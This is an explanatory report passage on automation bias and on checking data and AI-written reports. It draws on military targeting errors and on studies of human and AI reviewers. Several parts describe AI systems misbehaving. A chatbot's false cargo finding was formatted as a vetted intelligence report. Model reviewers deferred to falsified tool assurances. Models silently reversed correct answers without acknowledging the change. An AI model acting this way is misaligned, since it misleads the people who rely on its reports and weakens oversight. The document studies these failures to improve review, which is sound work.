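In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the US Army, which taught Patriot crews to trust the system, with the US Navy, whose officers keep closer control over what the Aegis system on their warships may do automatically. The Navy's practice hasn't prevented all such mistakes. The USS Vincennes, which had Aegis, shot down an airliner in 1988. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning American jets for missiles and destroyed one of them, as Task & Purpose reports. The Navy's investigation, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". These crews were judging live classifications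 of moving objects, often with very little time, whereas readers of a target list, which is a compiled report, usually have hours or days to compare a line with its source.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. An Associated Press story published by KTNV reported more than 165 dead, many of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites an estimate of 120 children killed.

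The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CNN examined satellite images and found that the two had been part of one compound in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

The US government has confirmed little about the strike. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a thorough investigation, while President Trump suggested that Iran might be to blame. By July, Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which takes that wording from Bloomberg, adds that the military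 had not officially accepted responsibility by late September.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed people. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the first findings of a military investigation, citing officials and others familiar with them. These people said that the United States was responsible, and that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Two sources told CNN the same. An official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the first findings pointed to an American strike. Three reports are stronger evidence than one, but the news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, or to people who had read the same document. The satellite images are firmer evidence that any record showing the whole compound as a military base was out of date.

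According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The same thing happened at the bus company, where the Northgate storekeeper corrected the depot's record but not the purchasing department's copy, and in Belgrade, where the right address was in a report that nobody used for targeting.

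The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency responded to questions about these faults by referring in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

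The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had been standing for at least three years. An analyst who looked for the fence could then have seen it even in the old imagery, but the database label still described a military site. Software that replaces old pictures with new ones won't correct a label unless a person or another program compares the two.

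### Warnings and "expediency"

In July, CNN reported that alerts in the software the Pentagon uses to prepare targets had warned commanders that the data were old, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams quotes CNN's report as saying that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen's later story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the decision to ignore the warnings to "expediency". Two of CNN's sources gave that explanation and said that commanders had been rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

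None of this has been officially confirmed. When The New Arab asked about the report, the Pentagon referred the outlet to CENTCOM, which hadn't replied by publication. CNN's sources don't seem to have said that an alert identified the building as a school. By their account, commanders knew they were relying on old data but didn't necessarily know what was wrong in it.

A commander could learn less from such an alert if many targets had one. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 600 carry an alert, and six of those 600 have become civilian buildings. An analyst who rechecks the flagged targets will find nothing wrong 99 times in 100, so the alerts may come to seem like a formality.

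They would still be worth following. If each recheck takes four hours, 100 analysts could finish all 600 in three eight-hour days and prevent six strikes on civilians. If the commanders couldn't wait, they could begin with the 400 targets that had no alert. This assumes the military had enough trained analysts, which is doubtful. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

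American targeting doctrine includes a separate, optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, according to The Decoder, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, as the laws of war require.

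The public can't yet compare these accounts with the military's own findings. The investigator submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, and in July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded its release, according to Cohen. CNN's sources said the military had not ordered the last stage of its usual post-strike review, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official disagreed, saying the independent investigation replaced that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

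### AI's disputed role, and the changes since

CENTCOM used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. The Decoder says Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of coordinates and enabled the military to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Pentagon officials insist that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike.

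None of these accounts shows whether the software suggested the school. A stale record is enough to explain the mistake, because planners working by hand from the same database would have found the same military label. AI may still have made the mistake more likely by producing targets faster than people could check them. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Military Times reports that it is still unclear whether a human verified this target, which makes it hard to say how much the software mattered.

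By September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its review of planned targets before a strike.

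These changes address one part of the problem, the failure to connect the analyst's note, or the fence, with the target. In the Los Angeles Times, some targeting experts had suggested a similar measure, an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that would send any mismatch to a person. But Maven can't correct the official database, so the next person to use it may see the same wrong label. If CNN's sources are right, the older software had already produced a warning and commanders went ahead anyway. More warnings will help only if commanders have to resolve them before a strike, and the published descriptions don't make clear whether the tighter procedures require this. They also include no figures on how many wrong labels the new version catches.

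### The Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship dates from the same war. CNN's Lillis and Cohen based their story on four anonymous sources, and Schuler (2026) summarizes it for the shipping news site gCaptain in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The Pentagon and the Special Operations Command's Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions.

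An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest to an AI chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was.

The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and the report circulated within the military. Experienced readers expect that someone has weighed the sources behind a report in this format, and the sourcing standards for intelligence reports exist to justify that expectation. A chatbot can reproduce the headings and tone without weighing any sources. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment knew when their advice came from an AI, but readers of this report may not have known, and so may have had no reason to apply any doubts they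 had about chatbots.

The military began to prepare an interception. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The later check supports the first claim, but the second is a guess about how China would have reacted.

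CNN's account, as Schuler gives it, does not explain why the officials looked again. They may have been following a normal procedure for boarding a foreign ship, or one person may have found the claim odd. The difference matters for preventing the next case, because a procedure will probably work again but a lucky suspicion may not. CNN also reported that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

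It is also unclear how much the chatbot was to blame. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says in its summary that an analyst misidentified the cargo. That can be true even though the chatbot made the inference, because the analyst passed it on without a check that would have exposed the error. If the analyst had the manifest to hand and didn't compare it with the answer, this was at least automation complacency. If the manifest was vague, which would be a good reason to ask a chatbot, the analyst may have had nothing simple to compare the answer with.

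### Hidden errors and overridden warnings

| Case | What the report's readers could see | Where the contrary evidence was | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, June 1980 | Missile counts that changed at random | Sensor data on other displays at the same command posts | Staff compared them and rejected the warning within minutes |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Precise coordinates with no caution attached | A 1997 report and officials who had visited the embassy | Nobody consulted them, and one officer's separate doubt came too late |
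| Minab, 2026 | A military label and, reportedly, alerts that the data were old | A 2019 note in an unlinked tool, and satellite images | Commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A finding in the standard format | The underlying intelligence | Officials re-examined it with aircraft already in the air |

The error was hardest to detect in Belgrade. A reviewer who read every line of the target sheet and checked every database would still have approved the strike, so asking reviewers to be more careful would not have helped. They needed information that the databases lacked, such as the word of a diplomat who had been to the embassy, or a note on the sheet explaining how the officer had located the building.

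The school at Minab was hidden in much the same way, but commanders were reportedly warned that the data was old. It is the only one of these cases in which they are said to have overridden an explicit warning. Automation bias is therefore a doubtful explanation, because it would mean that they believed the old record simply because it was in the database. If they knew the record was old and used it because there was no time to check, they would have been accepting a risk. Training on the dangers of trusting computers wouldn't change that decision, but a rule against putting targets with out-of-date records on the strike list might.

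The NORAD staff believed the sensors over the computer's finished warning, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. They had the sensor data in front of them, while the readers of the ship report had to find the intelligence behind it. But people also had a strong reason to check both reports, because a nuclear attack or a secret shipment of weapons parts is an extraordinary claim and acting on it could start a war. By contrast, the supply agency in Belgrade and the naval base in Minab were each one target among hundreds, and a military building on a list of military buildings doesn't look like an entry that needs checking.

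## Automatic checks on data and text

A program can test every line of a report before it goes out, including those that look normal to a reader. Each test compares the report with something else, such as the clock, the sender's own count or last week's figures, and can find only faults that make the two differ.

### Freshness checks and heartbeats

Suppose Northgate's scanner loses its connection on Monday at 4.10 p.m. The depot's computer still makes a new stock file every night from records that have stopped changing. At six on Friday morning the file is four hours old, so a check on the file's date passes, although the newest scan in it is nearly 86 hours old. A freshness check therefore has to use the time of the event, here the last scan, rather than the time a program made or copied the file.

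A small depot may use no parts over a quiet weekend, so an old scan doesn't always mean a fault. A 24-hour limit would cause false alarms on Sundays, while a four-day limit would miss Northgate's fault until Friday afternoon. A heartbeat message helps distinguish a fault from a quiet period. The scanner sends one every ten minutes, even if nobody has scanned anything, and the central system raises an alarm when three in a row fail to arrive.

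The heartbeat has to come from the part that might fail. If the depot's computer sends it, the messages will keep arriving after the scanner has lost its connection. A heartbeat should also look nothing like data. NORAD's line-check messages, a kind of heartbeat, could turn into false missile warnings in June 1980 because they had the same format as real warnings.

Neither check detects a box that the storekeeper scanned twice, since the scanner was working and the scan was recent.

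### Counts, totals and checksums

In a row-count check, the sender states how many rows it sent, and the receiver compares that number with how many arrived. This check would have exposed the loss of England's COVID-19 cases on the first day. The sender has to count the rows before the transfer, because a program that compares the rows it loaded with the rows in its own table will always find a match.

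A row count does not detect when a file has lost one row and repeated another. A control total, the sum of a column, usually catches this. If the file loses a row for 24 brake kits and repeats a row for 6 filters, the row count stays the same but the total quantity falls by 18.

A checksum is a number calculated from every character in a file. The sender and receiver each calculate it, and if a character changes during transfer, their results will almost certainly differ. Matching checksums show that the file was copied correctly, but they can't reveal errors that were already in it, such as a wrong stock count. Checksums stop being useful once a program joins or reformats the data, because those steps change the file on purpose.

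Identifiers can have a small checksum of their own, called a check digit. Suppose a part number has the digits a, b, c and d, and the company adds a fifth digit, e, chosen so that

5a + 4b + 3c + 2d + e

is a multiple of 11. The number 47120 is valid because 20 + 28 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 55. If someone types 47720, the sum is 73 and the software rejects it. Changing any single digit breaks the rule, because 11 is prime and both the weights and the digits are smaller than 11. A single mistyped digit can then no longer turn one real part number into another. (The company has to skip numbers for which e would be 10.) A check digit doesn't help when someone picks the wrong part from a list, because that part's number is valid too.

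### Range and trend tests

A range test rejects impossible values, such as −3 brake kits. A trend test compares a figure with earlier values. Neither requires anything from the sender, so a company can use them where no independent count exists. Both miss any error that looks normal, such as an incorrect count of 24 kits at a depot that usually has about 20.

Trend tests also flag real changes. In the ten-clinic example, the true count of infections was up by 26%. The health authority needed to see this increase most, but it was also the result most likely to fail a trend test. A program that withheld or smoothed that figure would have hidden the outbreak.

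A common rule flags any figure more than three standard deviations from its average. If the figures follow a normal distribution, the rule will flag 0.27% of correct ones, which is about 13 false flags every morning in a stock summary with 4,800 lines.

### Three checks on twelve feeds

Suppose the bus company has two faults on the same Friday. Each of its twelve depots normally sends a file of 400 rows covering 5,000 parts. Northgate's feed stopped working on Monday, though a file still arrives every night. Eastfield's file is cut off after 310 rows during the transfer, so it omits 1,100 parts. The total stock at the other ten depots hasn't changed since Thursday, and all ten have recent scans.

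| Check | Northgate (dead feed) | Eastfield (truncated file) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newest scan less than 24 hours old? | Fails, at 86 hours | Passes, at 11 hours |
| Do the rows received match the rows sent? | Passes, with 400 of 400 | Fails, with 310 of 400 |
| Is the company's total stock within 10% of Thursday's? | Passes | Passes |

The trend test misses both faults because the company's total falls only from 60,000 to 58,900, or 1.8%. If run on each depot separately, it would catch the fault at Eastfield, where stock seems to have fallen by 22%, but still miss the one at Northgate, where the figures have not changed. A test for figures that stay the same for several days would catch the Northgate fault, though it would also flag parts that nobody uses.

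After finding the faults, many programs would still carry Northgate's old figures forward. A safer program would print "no scans since Monday 4.10 p.m." instead, with a similar note for Eastfield. It can still publish the other ten depots' figures. It is probably better to leave the company total blank than to add those ten up and label the result "10 of 12 depots", because a manager who pastes 50,000 into the weekly briefing may leave out the label.

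A provenance record helps after a figure has been copied into other documents. For Northgate's brake kits, the record would give the depot, the time of the last scan, the time of each copy and the version of the parts register that the program used. A reader of the briefing could see from it that the figure was four days old. If the storekeeper later corrected 24 to 4, the software could list every document that contained the old number. But the record doesn't find errors by itself. It would accurately trace a figure from a double scan back to Northgate without showing that the scan was wrong.

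### Why most alarms can be false

Serious faults are rare in most reports, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company issues 1,000 reports, of which 5 are faulty, and a check catches 90% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. On average, it would flag about 20 sound reports and 4 or 5 faulty ones.

True alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

False alarms: 995 × 0.02 = 19.9

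Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) = 18%

The check classifies about 98% of the reports correctly, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. A pass is much more informative. On average, only 0.5 of the roughly 976 reports that pass are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from one in 200 to about one in 2,000.

Catching every fault would raise the 18% only to 20%, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%.

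A second check can help or hurt, depending on how it is combined with the first. Suppose the two checks are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent. If either check can raise an alarm, the company catches 4.95 of the 5 faulty reports but gets about 39 false alarms, and only 11% of alarms are real. If both checks must flag a report to raise an alarm, 91% of alarms are real, but the company catches only 4.05 faulty reports. Companies tend to add a new check after each incident and rarely remove one, which leads to more false alarms.

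### Warning or block

A warning lets the report go out with a note attached, while a block holds it until someone has resolved the alarm. In the example, a block would stop 4.5 faulty reports and delay 19.9 sound ones. It pays if

4.5 × L > 19.9 × D

where L is the loss from a faulty report and D the cost of delaying a sound one. The loss therefore has to be more than about 4.4 times the cost of a delay.

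A warning is less burdensome but works only if people act on it. If they act on one in five warnings, an average of 0.9 out of the 5 faulty reports are stopped. People are likely to act on a smaller share as they learn that most warnings are false, and urgency can lower that share too. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old data before the strike on the school in Minab.

Blocking a report has less obvious drawbacks. If a check blocks the stock summary, the director will probably open yesterday's, which has the same effect as carrying old values forward. Staff who have to get a report out may also widen a check's limits until the report passes.

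Whether a failed check should block a report depends on the check. A mismatch between rows sent and rows received is almost always a real fault, so it can justify blocking the report. An unusual trend may reflect an outbreak or a busy week, so it is better sent to someone who can call the clinic or the depot. Where a late report could be as dangerous as a wrong one, as with a missile warning, the system has to show the doubtful report immediately with the raw data beside it.

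### Linking claims to their sources

Checks based on row counts and totals don't work on prose. Numbers are the easiest part of a text to check, because a program can compare each one with its source table. It is better still for the program to insert the figures itself and leave only the wording to the language model. A sentence such as "brake stocks are adequate" doesn't correspond to a single cell, so the model has to link it to the rows and the rule that support it.

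A checking program can then test whether each link opens, whether the page is about the right subject and whether it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) applied these three tests to research reports from 14 language models. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but every provider's models scored lowest on factual support. When the models searched more, support got worse while the other scores stayed stable. A program that only opens the links would therefore pass many unsupported claims, and a long list of sources does not show that a report is well supported.

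A briefing with 50 cited claims would contain between 3 and 11 unsupported ones at the support rates of 78% to 94% measured on the 2025 research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* notes that the evaluation assumed the cited pages could be retrieved, so dead links would add to that number.

Checks also have to run on the final version, because revision can remove citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) had research agents revise their own reports. After an agent called Sonar reflected on its drafts, 68% of its reports had no citations. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 11.2 citations and 7 supported claims. Another agent, DR Tulu, kept its citation quality fairly steady, so the loss is avoidable.

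### AI reviewers that defer to faulty evidence

Developers usually have a second language model read a claim and its source and judge whether the source supports the claim. *Cross-Context Review* found that such reviewers miss many errors, especially contextual ones.

AI reviewers can also defer to a faulty tool, much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models check computer code for security flaws, one function at a time. The models also received notes from a code-analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances that flawed code contained the safety check it lacked or false alarms that sound code lacked a check it had. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out 16,572 audits.

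DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The rates for two other models fell by 19 points. False alarms did not have this effect, and the DeepSeek model's accuracy on sound code rose from 67% to 79% because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. Similarly, the British mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that their AI had not marked and dismissed more of its false alarms.

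Liu and Gao then tried to make the models check the assurances. Printing the relevant line of code beside each assurance didn't help, even when the line contradicted it. This is discouraging for provenance links, which are of little use to a reviewer that doesn't compare the claim with its source. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a gain that could be due to chance.

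Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then audited the function with a list of the notes it had refuted. In a test on new functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which could be due to chance.

When asked directly, the DeepSeek model rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 assurances were false, it would flag about 8 false ones and 20 true ones. It was far less reliable with warnings, rejecting 45% of the true concerns in the notes. An organisation could reasonably use such a model to check assurances, but should be wary of using it to dismiss warnings. The study covered only short pieces of code in two programming languages, so the rates for briefings may be quite different.

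In a small pilot in August 2026, Roy and colleagues had four of Anthropic's Claude models answer 20 yes-or-no questions about scans and X-rays, then gave them a false finding that contradicted the right answer. The models abandoned between 8% and 83% of their correct answers, depending on the model, when the finding came from an image-analysis tool, and between 77% and 89% when it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

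The gap doesn't prove that the models give more weight to radiologists than to tools, because they always received the radiologist's sentence but saw the tool's finding only if they ran the tool. One model didn't run it in 7 of 15 cases. Opus 5, the model least influenced by the tool, gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so it may have been ignoring the tool without evaluating it.

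The models' explanations almost never mentioned that the finding conflicted with their earlier answer. In one case, a model first described a diaphragm as having its normal curve, then described it as having lost that curve after seeing the false finding. The second explanation was confident and didn't mention the change. A system that uses AI reviewers should therefore save their verdicts before showing them any tool's output, because their later explanations can't be relied on to reveal that they changed their answer.

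### Why shared errors weaken a second model

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models may have been trained on much the same text, and in a reporting system they often read the same table. If that table is out of date, both will accept it, just as two human reviewers would. Choosing a second model from another company may not be enough. In Liu and Gao's replication with seven further models from four companies, false assurances swayed six more than false alarms did. The seventh resisted both but also called most of the sound code flawed.

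Shared errors also cause tests to overstate how well a reviewer will work in use. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 20% of the misreadings it tends to share with the first model. In a real draft with 30 slips and 70 misreadings, it would catch 27 + 14 = 41 of the 100 errors, while a company that had tested it only on planted slips would expect it to catch 90.

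Giving the reviewer different evidence may therefore help more than using a different model. A simple program that reads the depots' scan times can catch an error that the best language model would miss if it had only the finished table.

### What audit and banking rules demand

Some professions already have to make many of these checks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who relies on a report produced by the audited company to test the report's accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the report is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

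Accuracy and completeness need different tests. An auditor can check that the brake kits in a record exist by picking lines from the record and looking on the shelf, but has to start from the shelf to find kits that the record leaves out. The standard also requires auditors to resolve any conflict between two sources, so an auditor with the storekeeper's note couldn't simply rely on the 24 in the briefing. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, which is why the database checks before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade failed.

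When a company gives its auditor electronic data that it received from outside, a new rule requires the auditor to understand where the data came from and how the company handled them (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must also test whether the company changed the data, or test its controls. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' 2026 accounts are the first it covers. It does not protect the reader of a stock summary that has no bearing on the accounts.

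After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published principles for banks' risk data and reports, known as BCBS 239. It expects banks to reconcile their risk data with the sources, and defines reconciliation as "comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences". Banks should also measure how complete their data are, explain any gaps, keep a list of their validation rules and report errors through exception reports. The principle on timeliness sets no fixed age limit for data, which is sensible because some risks change within minutes and others over months.

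Banks have been slow to comply. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives supervisors' ratings of 31 of the world's most important banks, based on data from June 2022. More than six years after the expected date, only two banks fully met all the principles, and no principle was met by all 31. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, although tougher inspections may partly explain this. Most banks still received one of the top two ratings on most principles. The ratings measure how well banks have adopted the principles, not how many reports were wrong or what share of errors the banks' checks caught.

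More recent findings from Europe are similar. The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed 105 banks for its *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025). Their average overall score improved slightly, but structural weaknesses in risk data and reporting persisted. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) describes progress on these weaknesses as slow and reports that the relevant average score did not improve over the year.

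Provenance, which banks call data lineage, remains one of the hardest things to check. According to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), old and scattered systems make it difficult for banks to trace a figure from its origin to its final use. Some banks also still struggle to produce accurate reports at short notice in a crisis. The committee suggests that banks practise producing such reports in calm periods, and treat figures with more caution when they know the process behind them has shortcomings.

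## Human review, and what makes it catch more errors

An automatic check won't reveal that mechanics have already reserved 20 of Northgate's 24 brake kits unless someone has written a rule about reservations. A person who knows the depot might notice, but reviewers often miss errors of this kind. Researchers have tested several ways to help them catch more, mostly on small groups of students.

### Practice with real failures

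Letting a system fail during training could teach people what a failure looks like, which a warning alone doesn't do. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches. In the study, 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults.

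In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only received the warning missed the first fault that the aid did not flag, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. On the second such fault, the rates were 22% and 18%, so the first group apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the second group had learned from the training. Each group had only about ten people.

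The practice didn't carry over to another kind of error. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. In a companion experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, also from 2008, the failures during training were wrong diagnoses. They report that this practice made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them look for faults when the aid reported none. By the same logic, office staff who have practised spotting stale stock counts may not think to look for missing rows, so training should include an example of each.

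More checking wouldn't have prevented every wrong repair. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it.

Lessons about automation bias have had mixed results. Skitka prepared 144 students, working alone or in pairs, for a simulated flying task in one of three ways. The first group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and the second that they must. The third also had a lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The lesson did not reduce omission errors. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions, but it made no difference.

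The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Experience with AI isn't complete protection either. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The half whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the half whose advice had no planted errors. The study included no untrained doctors, so, like the comparison of West Point cadets with civilians, it doesn't show how much training helps.

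Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, wants the Army to test soldiers with failing AI at its combat training centres, where they are tired and under pressure. This would be much more realistic than an hour or two in a laboratory.

### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to have to justify a decision may examine the evidence more carefully. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

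Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on airline pilots. This may be because pilots' jobs already make them responsible for passengers' lives. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation. Beck and colleagues tested a related incentive by offering people a bonus for checking emissions figures accurately, but it didn't help. What people are accountable for probably matters more than how accountable they feel. If a manager complains whenever the stock summary is late but never asks about a wrong line, staff will learn to send it out quickly.

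### A second person

In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. One student in each pair flew the simulated aircraft and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The problems made the second student's workload realistic, but they also gave that student a reason to look away from the instruments.

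A second reviewer may also put in less effort because someone else has already done the work. Psychologists call this social loafing. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products after a first checker who made almost no mistakes. Over time they checked less often, and they missed more defects than people who checked alone.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which the robot had already marked defects. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2.

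Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager can't detect the problem by logging how long reviewers spend on a page or how much of it they open.

The low-prevalence effect could also explain the result. Students working alone found defects throughout the experiment, but those with the robot had already seen 240 boards on which it marked every defect. Either way, the second check was worthwhile. The robot found 94.8% of all defects, and a person who catches 3.3 of every 5 defects it misses raises the total to about 98.2%. If the students with the robot had caught defects at the same rate as those working alone, the total would have been 99.2%.

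A second reviewer who doesn't see the first one's verdict has less reason to relax, and one who uses a different source can catch errors that the first could not.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Once people have seen an answer, they may look for reasons to accept it. Asking them to decide before they see the AI's answer should make them think about the question and notice when the AI disagrees. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so the meal would have fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

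Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

| How people worked | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
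|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Overall, people were about as accurate with these designs as with the other kind of AI help. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

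Giving their own opinion first made less difference among the Milan radiologists, who still followed altered recommendations almost as often. Someone who is unsure of their first answer can still change it. The altered recommendations were also off by only one category, which may have made them hard to reject.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked the AI tool more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its review software by staff preference could therefore end up with the version that catches fewer errors.

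Each morning, before opening the stock summary, the operations director could write down estimates for five of its 4,800 lines. A large gap between an estimate and the reported figure would be a reason to ring the depot. The estimates would also show whether the director still has a sense of what normal stock looks like.

### Showing uncertainty and sources

In the meal experiment, some participants who saw the AI's suggestions immediately also saw its confidence level whenever it was uncertain. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. A figure such as 60% is a reason to be careful, but it gives people nothing to check. The French pathologists followed some wrong predictions despite low-confidence labels.

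People may catch more errors when an AI's answers express uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had an AI search tool answer medical questions. When it began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more often right.

A label is most useful when it shows a busy reader which lines to check. Suppose a report of 1,000 lines has ten errors, and the software marks 100 lines as doubtful, including seven of the errors. A reader who checks only those lines and catches 80% of the errors in them will find between five and six on average. Checking 100 random lines would find fewer than one. But the other three errors are in unmarked lines, which the lack of a mark implies are safe, so someone still has to check a few of those.

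Sources give readers something to compare with the answer. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The results from Irons and colleagues are consistent with this. In a routine report, a link to the relevant row is therefore likely to help more than a paragraph explaining why the figure is right.

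### Planted errors

None of these remedies tells an organisation how many errors its own reviewers miss. Planted errors can.

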